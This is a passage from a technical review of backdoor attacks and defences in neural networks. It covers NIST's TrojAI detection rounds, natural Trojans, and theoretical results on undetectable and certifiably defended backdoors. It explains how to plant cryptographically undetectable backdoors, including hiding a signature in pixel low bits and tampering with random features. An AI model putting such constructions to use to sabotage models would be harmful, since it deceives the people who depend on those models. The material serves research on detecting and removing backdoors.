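Reese and colleagues consider it a success for the programme that the Purdue group's detectors worked on more rounds over time. But the improvement was on earlier rounds, whose training models were already public. NIST also planned to release the test and holdout models after the first round, and if it did the same after later rounds, the teams had even more old models to practise on. A detector that works on both familiar and new models is useful, but this doesn't show that it would work on future ones.

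The last column is a better test of that, because no team could prepare for a round that did not yet exist. None of the detectors did well on a later round. The rounds all used image classifiers and were only a few months apart, so fairly modest changes were enough to defeat a detector that had passed a hidden test. But NIST changed several conditions at once, so the failures can't be attributed to new triggers alone.

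### Backdoors that nobody planted

A network can learn a shortcut by accident. If most photographs of cows in its training data show grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a "natural Trojan" if someone could exploit it like a planted trigger. A detector that searches for triggers can find a natural Trojan in a clean model and raise a false alarm.

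False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some came from models that often confused two classes. Others came from adversarial examples, because a small pattern that fools a clean network looks much like a recovered trigger. NIST tried to reduce both kinds by making the models accurate and training them to resist adversarial examples, but the teams still had to add filters to their detectors.

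One such filter, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspected trigger reproduces the ordinary difference between two classes. Suppose a detector finds a pattern that makes the network classify frogs as airplanes. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying these neurons' responses from airplanes to frogs should make the network classify the frogs as airplanes, and copying them the other way should make it classify airplanes as frogs. Ex-Ray then looks for the group that separates plain frogs from frogs with the suspected trigger. If the two groups overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural and dismisses the alarm.

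Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, of ABS by 17% to 41%, and of a scanner from SRI by 2% to 15%. Its designers found natural triggers especially common in the August 2020 round, when NIST was not yet training its models to resist adversarial examples.

The filter could also dismiss a real backdoor. Narcissus builds its trigger from features of the target class, so Ex-Ray might detect the same neurons responding to both and classify the trigger as natural. NIST's image rounds would not have exposed this problem because, as Reese and colleagues describe them, the triggers were polygons and filters unrelated to the target class.

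The overlap between natural and planted triggers is clearest in object detection, where a model locates and labels several objects in a picture. Purdue's team found that patches could succeed on naturally trained models more than 50% of the time. The triggers it recovered from backdoored models often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. The team's detector therefore also used the model's confidence about each object.

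Whether a natural Trojan counts as a false alarm depends on why the defender is testing the model. Someone investigating sabotage would be wrong to accuse the model's supplier, but someone deciding whether to use the model in a security camera might still want to reject it, since an attacker could exploit the weakness. TrojAI's scores measure only how well detectors find planted backdoors, because NIST labelled a model as backdoored only if NIST had planted a trigger in it.

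### From image classification to other tasks

TrojAI later covered object detection, language, malware and simulated agents. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked in one area often failed in another, though their general ideas carried over. The teams had to do substantial work to adapt their detectors.

An object detector makes many predictions per picture, rather than a classifier's one, which greatly enlarges the search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners took about 50 hours on average to check one model, while NIST allowed 10 minutes. Purdue cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds with a new method that concentrates on the most promising predictions and considers only polygon-shaped triggers.

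A detector's score could change sharply between rounds of the same task. The method that reached 0.99 on image classifiers in September 2022 scored 0.96 on object detectors from the August 2022 round, but 0.52 on those from February 2023. The earlier round had one dataset and two network designs, and the later one had several datasets and more varied designs. Purdue's trigger search scored 0.96 and 0.93 on the same two rounds. This fits Reese and colleagues' view that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

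### Lessons for defenders and organisers

Weight analysis is fast and trigger inversion gives more direct evidence, so one team proposed screening many models by their weights and then searching the suspicious ones for triggers. Reese and colleagues similarly recommend several layers of defence, including checking where data and models came from and monitoring models in use.

From 2024, NIST also ran separate rounds for removing backdoors. It scored them by a measure called fidelity:

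$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a method cuts the ASR from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A method that removes the backdoor by ruining the model scores close to 0. For clean models, only the fraction of clean accuracy kept counts, so unnecessary damage also lowers the score. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

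One lesson for the organisers was to provide fewer training models. In early rounds, they gave teams about a thousand labelled models, which few defenders would have. In some later rounds, they provided only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage methods that need less preparation.

A hidden test can still be too easy if the backdoors are simple to find. In a 2024 round for language models, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 on a test set of 12 models. The triggers were fixed phrases, and NIST found that a backdoored model would often complete the phrase when given its first word.

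The test models were also unusually well made. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a collection of leftover models, includes some that NIST left out of the tests because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low. Excluding them makes sense for a fair test, but a defender may receive a poorly trained model. The analysis of the 14 detectors found that backdoors were harder to detect in less accurate models.

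Backdoors are probably also much rarer among real models than in these tests, where about half of the models had one. Most alarms could then be false, as with the screening of live pictures, even though the AUC would be unchanged.

NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not measure a detector's general quality. Even a large test covers few of the possible conditions. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed roughly 300.

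Hidden models also do not test a detector against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a separate competition, included a track for evasive Trojans. Combining such a track with hidden models would show how well detectors work against an attacker who is trying to evade them. Organisers could also keep one family of triggers out of the training models and use it only in the test. They would still have to think of that family, but the teams could not prepare for it.

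## What can be proved about backdoors not yet designed?

Even a hidden test covers only triggers its organisers thought of, but a mathematical proof can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect, and that some defences stop every trigger within a stated limit. Most of these proofs concern models much simpler than an ordinary image classifier, or attacks much weaker than the usual ones.

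### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, with which it can get any application approved by changing a few details. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the classifier from one without a backdoor. Its proofs that such backdoors can be planted assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

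If the bank can only query the classifier, the company can use a digital signature to build the backdoor. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check with a public key. The company builds a signature checker into the network, next to the original classifier. The network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network overrides the classifier's normal answer.

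Suppose the signature has 512 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker could sign most of the picture and hide the signature in the last bit of each of 512 values, changing each value by at most one brightness level out of 255. An ordinary picture would almost never contain a valid signature.

This construction works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, and seeing some triggered pictures doesn't help anyone make new ones. A defender with the weights might still notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. But fine-tuning may not remove it, because they prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that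 further training by gradient descent changes nothing.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is possible for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One kind uses random Fourier features, where the trainer draws the hidden layer at random, leaves it fixed and trains only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

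The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, but tampers with the random numbers. They choose a secret key $k$ and draw each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to a picture then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the two-class network gives the opposite answer. To distinguish the tampered $g_i$ from honest random numbers, a defender would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard enough to base encryption on. For the other kind of network, which has one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron), the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group of points in a large random graph. Unlike the signature backdoor, the Fourier one is easy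 to copy, because anyone who has the same picture before and after the attack can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

### How far this applies to image classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This holds for a customer who can only query a model before using it. For example, an attacker could add a signature checker to a ResNet18, and neither AEVA nor any future detector that only queries the model could find it.

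The conclusion is too broad for a buyer who has the weights. The proofs require the hidden layer to keep the random weights the attacker drew. An ordinary image classifier also starts with random weights, but training changes them in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of the work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. The theorems also don't apply to BadNets, WaNet or Grond, which use no cryptography.

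A defender may still be able to block an undetectable backdoor when someone uses it. In the simplest version of the signature attack, a little random noise added to the image would alter the signed bits and make the signature invalid. The attacker can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, but only against noise much smaller than the trigger.

### Triggers that are also natural features

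Detection can be impossible in principle even when a backdoor uses no cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to other pictures pushed the network towards "cat". But an honest photographer could have produced a very similar dataset by taking pictures of cats in hats. If the two datasets were identical, a detector that had only the data would have to classify both the same way, so it would either miss the attack or wrongly flag the honest dataset.

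With a natural Trojan, the attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and an earlier study found that antlers make CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

The argument rests on examples and applies to a defender with no outside information. A defender who knows where the pictures came from, or who has trusted pictures of cats, can check whether hats are suspiciously common. The argument therefore shows that every detector needs an assumption about the data or the attack, but not how good that assumption can be.

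Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ measure how well networks classify a new picture with some feature after training on exactly $k$ pictures that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more picture:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A backdoor has to fail when the model trains on no poisoned pictures ($k = 0$) and work when it trains on all of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

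They prove that an exact search based on this assumption finds the poisoned pictures if a simple linear formula predicts well enough how each training picture affects the network. The exact search is too slow, so they used an approximation, which still required training 100,000 small networks for each attack. They tested eight dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and deleted the 10% of pictures with the highest scores, or 20% in one case. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three points.

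The assumption failed at first in one test with 5% poison. Each network was trained on half of the data, which already contained so many triggered pictures that one more made no difference. Training each network on 30% of the data instead fixed this. The method doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it requires measuring strength at a suitable number of pictures, and the defender doesn't know how many pictures the attacker poisoned.

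### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full model and must decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game, in which the trigger is a single whole input instead of a pattern that the attacker can add to many pictures:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
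2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

Drawing the trigger at random favours the defender, since real attackers choose their triggers. Without the random draw, an attacker could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

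The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. If the sample is small enough, it will probably contain none of the inputs that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The proof by Christiano and colleagues implies that the defender loses at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$ of the time. In the worst case, no strategy can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1/10{,}000$, the bound is 1.5%. If $d$ were a million, the same guarantee would hold only if the attacker changed at most one input in a billion, and the defender would need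 about 200 million samples for each new function. The VC dimension of a neural network can grow with its number of weights, which is often in the millions, so the guarantee is of little practical use for image classifiers.

The general strategy can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient learning algorithm does. They also prove that no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size, even if the defender can examine the circuit and already has the trigger. The second proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker uses it to hide one altered answer in a function whose answers all look random. Image classifiers are very different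 from such functions, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient defence for ResNets.

Some models, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a "leaf". If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them works only if its trigger reaches an unusually deep leaf in either the original or the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches a leaf 20 questions deep, because each such leaf receives at most one input in $2^{20}$. This check takes no longer than using the tree once. Nobody has found an equally simple check for image networks.

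### Attackers who can only change labels

In the undetectability theorems, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data is more limited. To respond to new triggered inputs, the network has to learn the rule that separates them from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail.

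Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

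The theorem narrows the earlier results less than it might seem to, because it covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get before an attack. The theorem also assumes that the attacker uses the same kind of triggered inputs in training and after training. Narcissus and Adap-Blend use weaker triggers in training than afterwards, so the theorem does not appear to cover them.

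An attacker who edits the weights is not limited in this way. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. A defender can read those weights and still have no efficient way to work out the trigger.

### Guarantees for every trigger within a bound

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a given prediction. *Backdoor Learning* presents such defences as a way to end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapted a defence against adversarial examples, in which the defender adds random noise many times and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea further.

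With RAB, the defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to every picture in each copy, and trains one network per copy. The networks then vote on each test picture. A faint trigger makes little difference to pictures that already contain a lot of noise, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose that the attacker adds one pattern $\delta$ to at most $r$ training pictures, and that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the pattern cannot have changed the result as long as

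$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The defender estimates the shares from a finite number of networks, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Take the 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures from the worked example, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For $\sigma=1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the bound is

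$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{150}}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.105$$

A 3×3 patch covers 27 colour values, so the certificate allows each to change by about 0.02, or 5 of 255 brightness levels. The black-and-white patch in the example is far outside this limit. If it changes each value by 0.5 on average, its norm is at least 2.6, so the certificate would not cover it even in a single training picture. For a trigger spread evenly over the whole picture, the certificate allows each value to change by less than half a brightness level.

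More noise would raise the limit, but noise with $\sigma=1$ is already as large as the difference between black and white. Weber and colleagues report that clean accuracy typically falls because the noisy training pictures no longer resemble the test pictures. They reduce this drop by adding similar noise to the test pictures. The defender also needs enough computing power to train all the networks.

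The certificate guarantees only the answer that the networks would have given if the pattern had been left out of the training pictures. The 150 frogs, trucks and cats would still be labelled "airplane", and the guaranteed answer could be wrong for that reason or any other.

Another kind of certificate assumes a limit on the number of poisoned pictures instead of the size of the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* discusses a method of this kind by Levine and Feizi. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a vote among them. If the division doesn't depend on the pictures' contents, each altered picture affects only one network. Changing one vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so $r$ altered pictures cannot change the result if the lead is greater than $2r$. This holds for any trigger, including warps, sample-specific patterns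 and types not yet designed, and for false labels too.

This kind of voting reduces accuracy. To withstand 150 poisoned pictures, the winning class needs a lead of at least 301 votes, so there must be at least 301 networks. Dividing CIFAR-10 between them leaves each with about 166 pictures, or 17 per class. Networks trained on so little data make many mistakes and rarely produce such a large lead. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features appear in only a few training pictures, so most of the networks would be trained without them. They conclude that such methods can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned pictures while keeping competitive accuracy.

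Both certificates require control of training. For a buyer with a finished network, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of each incoming picture. This guarantees that two very similar pictures get nearly the same output, so a small trigger can't change the answer much. But the buyer has to guess how large a trigger might be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger than the buyer guessed. An attacker can also corrupt the network's answers for a chosen picture and everything close to it, so the average is just as wrong.

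### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by querying the network on inputs far from the suspicious one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100 but makes errors on 15% of inputs, and you want to know 27 + 58. You can pick a random number, such as 34, and have the program compute 27 + 34 = 61, then 58 − 34 = 24, and then 61 + 24 = 85. If the errors are spread at random, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. If you repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result, a mistake is very unlikely, and you don't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

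The same approach works on a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, extends the line through the model's answers at those points to the suspicious input, and takes the median of many such estimates. Each point on its own is a typical random input, where an accurate model is almost always right. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input, but the error does. For an input with $n$ values, the basic method needs the model to be about $20n$ times as accurate as the result it guarantees. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that is a factor of about 61,000.

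Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomial functions and functions built from a few strong wave-like patterns, such as shallow decision trees. For the second kind, the defender can recover an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures each one again with their own data.

These methods need no access to the model's weights and assume nothing about the backdoor, so they work even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few labelled samples. The attacker may choose the triggered input, unlike in the game by Christiano and colleagues. The defender must assume that the true labels follow a simple, known kind of rule and that the inputs have a known distribution, such as a uniform one. Neither assumption holds for photographs of frogs and airplanes, so Goldwasser and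 colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real networks.
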